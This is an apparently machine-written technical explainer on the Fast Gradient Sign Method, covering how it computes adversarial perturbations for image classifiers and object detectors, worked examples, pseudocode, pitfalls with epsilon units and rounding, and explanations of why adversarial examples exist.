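# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and its use with detection losses and other objectives

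## Input gradients, logits and the outputs of an object detector

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) generates adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It shifts every input value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of a gradient, and needs only one gradient computation. Engineers use it to test how easily small changes cause a model to make mistakes. It also works on object detectors, which locate and label many things in one picture, but the tester must first choose which number to take the gradient of.

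### The slow method that came first

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They took an image $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier output $l$ while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a substitute:

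$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\ l), \qquad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the prediction towards $l$. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose routine that takes many steps and estimates the curvature of the function as it goes. The right balance $c$ is unknown in advance, so the whole optimisation has to run again for each value tried. (The paper asks for the smallest $c$ that works, which looks like a slip, since a small $c$ makes distortion cheap. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the search as one for the $c$ that gives the nearest adversarial image.)

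The attack worked on every sample and every network tested. Random noise did far less damage, so the direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero.

One use for adversarial examples is to train on them, which requires generating new ones throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this had been impractical because it required a computationally intensive constrained optimisation in the inner loop. A cruder, one-step method would therefore be useful even if it did not find the smallest possible change to the input.

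### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Suppose a model that knows three classes gives an image the logits 3 for bus, 2 for truck and 0 for car. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves them unchanged. The bus logit is 1 higher than the truck logit, which makes bus $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable as truck, regardless of the car logit.

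Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is $-\ln 0.705 = 0.35$ if the picture shows a bus, and 3.35 if it shows a car.

Many detectors use a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, instead of softmax, and apply it to each logit separately. The same three logits give scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.50, which need not sum to 1. Lowering only the bus logit leaves the truck score unchanged, whereas under softmax it would raise the score of every other class.

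### The gradient with respect to the input

The input gradient measures how the loss, or any other number the model computes, would change if each pixel changed a little while the weights stayed fixed. Training instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, with the image held fixed.

A toy model shows both. Let the image have two pixels, $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, and let the logits be

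- bus: $4x_1 + 2x_2 = 3$
- truck: $6x_1 - 2x_2 = 2$
- car: $-2x_1 + 2x_2 = 0$

These are the logits from above. For softmax with cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is simply the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. With bus correct, that gives −0.295, 0.260 and 0.035. Multiplying back through the weights gives the input gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = 4(-0.295) + 6(0.260) - 2(0.035) \approx 0.31$$

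$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = 2(-0.295) - 2(0.260) + 2(0.035) \approx -1.04$$

So brightening the first pixel raises the loss, and darkening the second raises it more than three times as fast. The training gradient for the same image would have six numbers, one per weight, which an optimiser would use to lower the loss.

Backpropagation computes the input gradient of a deep network by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, from the loss back to the input. Training already requires carrying derivatives back through the later layers to reach the weights of the early ones, so carrying them one layer further, to the pixels, adds little computation. One forward pass and one backward pass yield the whole input gradient, which for a 640 by 640 colour image is an array of 1,228,800 derivatives with the same shape as the image.

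### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is a list of numbers, one per input value, and there is more than one way to measure its size. For $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0)$, the max norm, written $L_\infty$, is 0.04, the largest entry ignoring sign. The Euclidean norm, written $L_2$, is 0.05, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The two norms hardly differ on three numbers, but they can differ greatly on an image. If every one of those 1,228,800 values moves by 0.01, the max norm is still 0.01 but the Euclidean norm is about 11. A limit on the max norm lets a tester change every value a little, but such a change has a large Euclidean norm, so a limit on that norm favours larger changes in fewer places.

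FGSM limits the max norm of the change it makes to an image, and this limit is written ε (epsilon). An ε reported for an attack may not bound the total change. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that some attack methods treat ε as a strict bound on the finished image, while others apply it only to each step. One method, run with ε = 5, produced changes with a max norm of 7.

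### White-box access, transfer and targets

The tester needs white-box access to the model to compute an input gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines this as complete access, including the architecture and parameters; Winter and colleagues add the training procedure and the training data. The narrower definition is enough for FGSM, which requires the weights and code that gradients can flow through. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's outputs.

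Someone without access to a model's gradients can still compute a perturbation on a different model and try it on the first. If it works on both, it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits with two small networks, one with 200 units in each hidden layer and one with 100. Examples made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and examples made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Gaussian noise of larger size (0.1, against roughly 0.06) fooled neither network, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the transfer. A perturbation that fails to transfer is poor evidence that the second model is robust, because one made directly on that model may succeed easily.

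A test is targeted if its goal is a chosen wrong output, such as labeling a bus as a truck, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The L-BFGS search was targeted. A detector can be wrong in more ways than a classifier. It can miss an object, give it the wrong label, put the box in the wrong place, or report an object that isn't there.

### What a detector outputs

A classifier returns one set of scores for the whole image, while a detector returns a set for each of many candidate boxes, most of which contain nothing of interest. Each box has four numbers for its position and size and one logit per class. To mark empty boxes, some detectors give each box a separate objectness score for whether it contains any object, and others add a "background" or "no object" class.

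Software then reduces the candidates to the short list that a user sees. It first discards boxes whose best score is below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, and removing the duplicates requires a measure of overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, two 100-by-100-pixel boxes, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

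Non-maximum suppression (NMS) sorts the boxes by score, keeps the best one, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Suppose two boxes surround the same bus, with scores of 0.90 and 0.85 and an IoU of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, NMS keeps the first and deletes the second.

Now suppose a perturbation cuts the first box's score to 0.10 and leaves the second box's score unchanged. NMS no longer deletes the second box, so the user still sees a bus, with a score of 0.85. An objective computed only from the final detections can miss this second box, which is why detection objectives generally use the raw candidates. Another reason is that thresholding and NMS either keep or delete each box, and a deleted box passes no gradient back to the image.

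### Three families of detector

Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). For a typical image of 1000 by 600 pixels, its first stage scores about 20,000 reference boxes, or anchors, for objectness, and NMS at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000. The second stage takes the top-ranked proposals, typically 300, and predicts a class and a refined box for each (*Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors*, 2016).

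One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes together in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO detector, which divided the image into a 7-by-7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. A box's final score for a class was its confidence multiplied by the cell's probability for that class, so a low value of either made the score low.

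Transformer detectors start from a fixed set of learned queries, each of which yields one box and a softmax over the classes plus "no object". Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced the first widely known one, DETR. Its training matches each real object to exactly one query, and the model learns not to produce duplicates, so it needs no NMS. (The family lines are partly convention. Winter and colleagues file DETR under one-stage, since it too predicts objects directly.)

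Newer YOLO models can also run without NMS. *YOLOv10* (2024) trains two output heads at once. One learns from several matching boxes per object and the other from a single match, and only the second runs at inference, without NMS. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar design but keep the denser head as an option at inference. They also write that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS. In tests of a two-headed model, the gradient should run through the head that will produce the final boxes.

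The detector's family also affects how well attacks transfer. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors such as DINO, a successor of DETR. A perturbation computed on a YOLO model may therefore reveal little about a transformer-based detector.

### Scoring a detector with mAP

The usual accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its label matches a real object and its IoU with that object's true box exceeds a threshold. A second box on the same object counts as a false alarm, which is part of why duplicates lower the score. Redmon and colleagues reported that NMS added 2–3% in mAP even for their grid design, which produced few duplicates.

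To compute mean average precision (mAP), the evaluator ranks all detections of each class by confidence and moves down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the classes.

mAP depends heavily on the IoU threshold. According to Winter and colleagues, attack papers generally set it at 0.5, while Carion and colleagues, like most work on the COCO benchmark, average over several thresholds. The box shifted by 20 pixels has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.75. mAP values, and the drops that attacks cause in them, are comparable only if they were measured under the same convention. Even then, you can't tell from a fall in mAP whether the labels or the boxes went wrong.

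## How to compute the perturbation

The sign step adds a perturbation η (eta) to the image $x$. One formula gives it:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

The objective $J$ is the number that the tester wants to raise. In the original method, it is the training loss. $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0.

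### Where the formula comes from

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the precision of image data. An 8-bit image cannot record brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not change its output when every pixel changes by less than that. Limiting the change to each pixel in this way limits the max norm of the perturbation.

The tester therefore wants the η that raises $J$ the most while no entry exceeds ε in either direction. An exact answer is again out of reach for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced $J$ with its first-order approximation, a straight-line extrapolation from the gradient $g = \nabla_x J$ at the original image:

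$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

They then stated the answer without the steps, but the steps are short. $J(x)$ is fixed, so only the sum matters. Each $\eta_i$ appears in one term of the sum and has its own limit, $-\epsilon \le \eta_i \le \epsilon$, so the best value for one pixel does not depend on the values for the others. If $g_i$ is positive, the term is largest at $\eta_i = \epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\eta_i = -\epsilon$. The term equals $\epsilon|g_i|$ in both cases, and the total predicted gain is

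$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The size of $g_i$ affects how much pixel $i$ contributes to the gain, but not how far the pixel should move. (*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) applies the same argument to training to show that changing every weight by the sign of its gradient is the steepest step under the max norm.) Multiplying $J$ by a positive constant also leaves the step unchanged, so the code can either sum or average the loss over a batch.

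*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for a smooth loss, the error of the approximation shrinks with the square of ε. In the two-pixel bus model from earlier, the input gradient is about (0.308, −1.038), so a step with ε = 0.1 brightens the first pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 and darkens the second from 0.5 to 0.4. The predicted increase in loss is 0.1 × 1.346 ≈ 0.135, but the loss actually rises from 0.349 to 0.529, an increase of 0.180. With ε = 0.05, the predicted increase is 0.067 and the actual increase is 0.079. Halving the step reduces the error from 0.046 to 0.011, about a quarter of its original size.

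The model still predicts "bus" after both steps. A step can raise the loss without changing the predicted label, and here "truck" scores higher than "bus" only when ε exceeds 1/6.

### Euclidean limits and raw gradients

Suppose the tester limits the Euclidean norm of η to ε instead. The pixels now share one budget, so moving one of them further leaves less for the rest, and it pays to spend more where the gradient is larger. The sum to maximise can also be written as a product of lengths and an angle:

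$$\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i = \|\eta\|_2\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. With the length fixed, the product is largest when the angle is zero, so the best perturbation points straight along the gradient:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{predicted gain} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

Chan (2020) presents this in lecture slides as the Euclidean version of FGSM. Limiting the sum of the absolute changes (the $L_1$ norm) concentrates the perturbation further. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) shows that the best perturbation then puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest gradient.

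*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) uses the same product of length and cosine to analyse the sign step. The sign step usually points in a somewhat different direction from the gradient, which lowers the cosine, but it has the greatest length the max norm allows.

Another variant, which Wiyatno and colleagues list as the Fast Gradient Value method, adds a multiple of the raw gradient. The size of the step therefore depends on the size of the gradient, which can be tiny. With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is −0.1 when the model gives that class a probability of 90%, but only −0.0001 at 99.99%. A raw-gradient step therefore hardly changes the images on which the model is most confident, whereas the sign step moves them as far as any others.

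Goodfellow and colleagues also generated training examples by adding the scaled gradient, or by rotating the image slightly towards the gradient. Neither method improved the trained model nearly as much as the sign step. They suggested that the examples from these two methods may be easier for a model to resist.

### A worked example with four inputs

Take a linear model with weights $w = (0.5, -1, 0.25, 2)$, no bias, and the input $x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$. Its score is

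$$0.1 - 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.2$$

and the model answers "yes" if the score is positive. The tester wants to lower the score with ε = 0.1. The formula raises its objective, so the objective should be minus the score, and its gradient is $-w$. The sign step is then (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which changes the input to (0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2). The new score is

$$0.05 - 0.7 + 0.075 + 0.4 = -0.175$$

The score fell by 0.375, which equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 3.75). The match is exact because a linear model has no approximation error.

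For comparison, a raw gradient step scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.1 moves the fourth input by the full 0.1 and the others by less. It lowers the score by only about 0.266, which is still enough to turn this "yes" into a "no". With a starting score of 0.3, only the sign step would change the answer.

| Step | Change to the inputs | Largest entry | Euclidean size | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
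| Sign step | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.175 |
| Raw gradient, same largest entry | (−0.025, +0.05, −0.0125, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.115 | −0.066 |
| Raw gradient, same Euclidean size | (−0.043, +0.087, −0.022, −0.174) | 0.174 | 0.2 | −0.261 |

The ranking reverses in the last row, where the two steps have the same Euclidean size. The raw gradient does more damage there, but it moves the fourth input by 0.174 to do so. The sign step is the best one only under a max-norm limit, so a comparison of two attacks is hard to interpret unless both are limited in the same norm.

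### Why many tiny changes add up

In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average absolute size $m$, the sum of the absolute weights is $mn$. The sign step therefore changes the score by

$$\epsilon m n$$

The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε regardless of the number of inputs, but its effect on the score can grow in proportion to that number. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the main reason adversarial examples exist. Earlier explanations were based on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

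A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With an average absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 8/255, each value changes the score by only about 0.00003, but together they change it by 4.7. Random noise of the same max norm changes the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, and all the weights have the same absolute size, the score typically changes by about 0.012. The sign step changes it nearly 400 times as much, a factor equal to the square root of $n$, the number of input values.

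The argument holds only if $m$ stays roughly constant as $n$ grows, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose an engineer doubles an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four, and gives each copy a quarter of the original weight. There are now four times as many inputs, but the score and $\epsilon m n$ stay the same. A model's fragility depends on how large the sum of its absolute weights is compared with the scores it gives ordinary images, not on image size alone.

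### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Logistic regression passes a linear score through a sigmoid to choose between two classes. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The training loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)}\right)$$

This loss always rises when $y(w^\top x + b)$ falls, so the perturbation that raises it most is the one that lowers $y(w^\top x + b)$ most. That quantity is linear in $x$, and its steepest fall under the max norm is $\eta = -y\,\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. FGSM gives the same η. No other perturbation within the limit does more damage, however large ε is. (The predicted gain in the loss remains approximate, because the loss curves. Only the step is exact.)

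Under the worst perturbation, the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues print a slightly different expression that also multiplies the ε term by $y$. It is correct for $y = 1$, but for $y = -1$ it would make the perturbation reduce the loss, so it is presumably a mistake.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with a linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after a sign step with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Guessing would give an error of about 50%. After the step, the model misclassifies any image whose original margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ was below $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so about 99% of the digits must have had a margin smaller than a quarter of the summed absolute weights.

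A change of a quarter of the brightness range is large and easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so a shift of 0.25 leaves the two distinguishable, and people can easily read the altered digits. The same ε would be much harder to justify on a photograph. The result also applies to a linear model with two classes. Even with softmax over several classes, there is usually no single perturbation that aligns with every class's weights, and in a deep network the step's effectiveness depends on how accurate the linear approximation is over a distance of ε.

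### The procedure, step by step

In pseudocode, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1:

```
set model to evaluation mode
x      = image / 255
J      = loss(model(normalise(x)), label)   # forward pass
g      = gradient of J with respect to x    # backward pass
x_adv  = x + eps * sign(g)
x_adv  = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
x_adv  = round(255 * x_adv) / 255
output = model(normalise(x_adv))
```

Evaluation mode matters because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales activations using statistics from the current batch. In evaluation mode, dropout is off and batch normalisation uses stored averages, so the gradient is that of the model users will run.

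The forward pass then computes the loss, and the backward pass computes its gradient with respect to the image. Training needs gradients only for the weights, so the tester has to request the image gradient before the forward pass. In PyTorch, the tester does this by setting the image's `requires_grad` flag to `True`.

The next line takes the sign of the gradient, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image. This can push some pixels below 0 or above 1, outside the valid range, so the code clips them back. The clipped result is still optimal under the linear approximation. The limits of 0 and 1 can narrow the interval in which a pixel can move, but the best choice is still one end of that interval, and clipping puts the pixel there.

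Rounding makes the result a valid 8-bit image. The last line runs the model again on the finished image, because the gradient only predicts the perturbation's effect.

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, gives a complete version in PyTorch for a small MNIST classifier. His code leaves out the rounding and skips any image that the model already gets wrong, counting it as an error. It prints the accuracy on 10,000 test images at seven values of ε:

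| ε (scale 0 to 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 96.1% | 87.4% | 71.1% | 48.6% | 27.2% | 14.1% |

According to the tutorial, accuracy falls to the level of random guessing between 0.25 and 0.3, but 14.1% is still above the 10% that guessing would give. The trained model can be downloaded, so a tester can run new code on it and compare the results with these figures.

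### What "fixed magnitude" means

The sign step moves every entry by exactly ε, with two exceptions. First, an entry whose gradient is exactly zero does not move, because software follows the convention sign(0) = 0, which *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) states explicitly. Under the linear approximation, moving such an entry in either direction would not change the objective. Second, clipping to the pixel range [0, 1] shortens or removes some steps. A pixel at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, and a fully black pixel cannot get darker. Much of an MNIST image is black background, so clipping removes nearly every downward step on those images.

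If all $n$ entries move by ε, the Euclidean size of the perturbation is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For a 224×224×3 image and ε = 8/255 (on the 0-to-1 scale) that is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

The perturbation's size is nearly the same for every image, regardless of the image's content or the gradient's magnitude. A smaller value means that some entries moved by less than ε. If 30% of the entries had zero gradients and stayed in place while the rest moved by ε, the size would drop from 12.2 to $12.2 \times \sqrt{0.7} \approx 10.2$.

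### The units of ε

A value of ε can't be interpreted without its scale, because models take pixels in different units. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan et al., 2019) lists several conventions for converting an 8-bit pixel value $i$. The table includes these and Inkawhich's convention, and gives the ε in each that corresponds to a change of 8 grey levels out of 255.

| Conversion | Where | Width of the range | ε for 8 levels |
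|---|---|---|---|
| $i/255 - 0.5$ | Inception-v3 in the code of ZOO, a black-box attack | 1 | 0.031 |
| $2i/255 - 1$ | Inception-v3 in Keras, a neural-network library | 2 | 0.063 |
| $i - \text{mean}$ | VGG and ResNet in Keras | 255 | 8 |
| $(i/255 - 0.1307)/0.3081$ | Inkawhich's MNIST model | 3.25 | 0.102 |

A published ε can mislead a reader who assumes the wrong pixel scale. An example for Captum, a library for analysing PyTorch models, runs FGSM with ε = 0.16 on images that range from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the best-known demonstration of FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet gave an image. They explain that this ε matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion, so it is one grey level. A reader who assumed a 0-to-1 scale would calculate 1.8 levels.

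Stating ε in grey levels, such as 8/255, avoids most of this confusion. It also helps with rounding.

### Rounding to 8 bits

Pixel values in an 8-bit image are whole numbers, so saving the perturbed image rounds the step unless ε is a whole number of grey levels. On the 0-to-1 scale, for example, ε = 0.01 is 2.55 levels, which rounds to 3, so the saved image exceeds the stated limit by 18%. If ε is below half a level, the step rounds to zero and the saved image is identical to the original.

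Bu and colleagues measured the effect of converting pixel values to whole numbers by counting how many adversarial examples still worked afterwards. For FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3, which is 76.5 levels, the success rate fell from 98.61% to 98.58%. With ε = 76/255, it did not fall.

Attacks that look for the smallest change did much worse on photographs. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate fell from 100% to 10%, and that of DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes, fell from 100% to 23%. These attacks stop just past that point, so a rounding error of half a level can reverse the label change. The success rates come from different models and datasets, and Bu and colleagues warn against using them to rank the tools.

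*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack and predicted that rounding would degrade its examples only slightly. It also describes how to repair this degradation by searching nearby images with whole-number pixel values, and all its reported success rates include the effect of rounding. The two papers agree that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1.

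*DMS* (2024) lists three common ways to convert pixel values to whole numbers: rounding up, cutting off the decimals, and rounding to the nearest whole number. Cutting off the decimals is risky even when ε is a whole number of levels, because computers store fractions inexactly. A pixel that should move from 128 to 120 may come out as 119.99999 and end up at 119, nine levels away instead of eight. Rounding to the nearest whole number avoids this. The file format should be lossless, such as PNG, because JPEG compression changes the pixels again.

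### Faults in the computation

Most faults in an FGSM computation weaken the attack without crashing the program, so a tester can easily wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

The most common mistake is probably applying ε after normalising the input. In Inkawhich's model, normalised values are pixel values divided by 0.3081 (after a shift), so a step of 0.25 in normalised units changes a pixel by only 0.077. On his curve, accuracy would then be between 87% and 96% instead of 27%. The simplest check is to load the saved image, subtract the original and find the largest difference, which should be ε on the pixel scale. Taking the gradient with respect to the normalised image is harmless, because normalisation divides by a positive number and so doesn't change the gradient's sign. Inkawhich's code does this, then converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale before adding ε.

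A related mistake is to clip normalised values to the range 0 to 1. Inkawhich's normalised pixels run from −0.42 to 2.82, so clipping them would turn black pixels dark grey and white ones mid-grey. Accuracy would then fall for reasons unrelated to the gradient. Keeping ε = 0 in the list of values reveals this mistake, because the perturbed and clean accuracies should be identical there.

With the wrong sign, the step makes the model more confident in the correct answer. In the four-input example, the score would rise to 0.575 instead of falling to −0.175. Over a test set, the loss drops as ε grows, and accuracy stays level or improves. The usual cause is code from a targeted attack, which subtracts the step to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label.

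Another possible error is to leave out the sign function. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) print FGSM without it in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, giving the formula as the image plus ε times the gradient. Code that follows this formula computes a raw-gradient step, so its perturbation contains many different values instead of only −ε, 0 and ε before clipping.

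If the model is in training mode, dropout makes the gradient random, so two runs on the same image give different perturbations. Batch normalisation makes the perturbation depend on the other images in the batch. It also updates its stored averages on every forward pass, so the test gradually changes the model and its accuracy on clean images drifts. Detectors are especially prone to these problems because some detection libraries return their losses only in training mode. With those libraries, the tester has to switch the dropout and batch-normalisation layers to evaluation mode individually.

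An attack that works in memory will fail on the reloaded file if rounding removes the perturbation when the image is saved, so success rates should be measured on reloaded files. Saving can also corrupt an image that wasn't clipped, because converting −8 to an unsigned 8-bit number may wrap it around to 248, which leaves bright specks in the darkest areas.

The predicted gain gives a more general check. The tester picks a very small ε, such as 0.001 on the pixel scale, leaves out the rounding, and divides the actual rise in the objective by the predicted gain, $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. The ratio should be close to 1 if few pixels hit the limits of the range. In the two-pixel bus model it is 1.003. A ratio near −1 means the sign is wrong, and a ratio near 0.31 in Inkawhich's model would mean the code applied ε after normalisation. If the ratio changes from run to run, some layer is still in training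 mode.

Using an established library avoids many of these faults. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 attack implementations and found that FGSM gave similar results in five libraries, while the results of more complicated methods sometimes differed between libraries. It scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack had found, with 100% as the best possible score. One version of APGD, a multi-step method, scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in another library, whose default settings restarted the attack five times and used up the permitted number of queries.

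However, using a library does not make the units of ε clear. Papernot and colleagues ask authors to report the library version, the attack and its settings, but their example sentence, which reports an accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM "with eps of 0.3", gives no scale for ε.

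## When one step is enough and when it misleads

A correctly computed sign step can still fail to fool a vulnerable model, because it relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks behave linearly enough for one linear step to fool them. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train, and according to the hypothesis, this also makes them easy to attack. One such part is the ReLU unit, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Another is the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions.

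### The evidence of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the sign step on three undefended models. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model | Images | ε | Error | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
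| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The softmax classifier, whose logits are exactly linear in the pixels, made the most mistakes, but the deep networks were far more confident in theirs. (The CIFAR-10 images had gone through preprocessing that left them with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so that ε is not a tenth of the pixel range.)

They also plotted the maxout network's ten logits for one image of a 4 as ε varied. The logits changed in straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. For this one image and network, the plot shows a broad, continuous region of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might instead be rare points scattered densely through the input space, like rational numbers among the reals.

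Broad regions would help explain transfer. To a first approximation, a perturbation raises a second model's loss whenever it has a positive dot product with that model's gradient, so it doesn't need to match the gradient's direction closely. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when the maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an example made on the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for an RBF network, which responds strongly only near stored reference points and is far from linear.

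The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. That fits the hypothesis, although such networks also generalise poorly. These results, all from small models of 2014, show that one linear step can be enough, but they don't explain why the models' gradients point in such damaging directions.

### Tilted boundaries and fragile features

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the number of inputs can't be the main cause of adversarial examples, because the original score also grows with the number of inputs if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits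 took perturbations with a Euclidean size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel for both.

They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its prediction, an attacker has to turn the black half grey or lighter, which a person would notice.

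Their own explanation starts from the fact that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose one input, $x_1$, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while a second input, $x_2$, stays within 0.01 of zero. Classifiers with the scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 20x_2$ are both always right on these data, because $20x_2$ never exceeds 0.2 in size. A sign step with ε = 0.05 on the input (1, 0) lowers the first classifier's score to 0.95 but the second's to −0.05, which changes its answer. The second classifier's boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary, so ordinary test images never reveal the weakness.

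Tilting explains why only some linear models are vulnerable, and why random noise does little harm, since it seldom points towards the boundary. Tanay and Griffin found that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the effect in SVMs. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt. It is less clear why separately trained networks would tilt in the same direction, as transfer seems to require.

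Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation that covers transfer. They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from the image, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robust if this average stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of every image. Training for accuracy gives a model no reason to prefer robust features to useful but fragile ones.

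Researchers tested whether fragile features are useful by giving each training image a new target class, perturbing the image slightly until a standard classifier predicted that class, and storing it under the new label. Every label in the resulting dataset looks wrong to a person. A new network trained only on this dataset still achieved good accuracy on unmodified test images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify ordinary images.

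In a contrasting second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set restricted to the features that an adversarially trained model used, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. Different networks can learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, which would explain why perturbing those patterns fools several of them.

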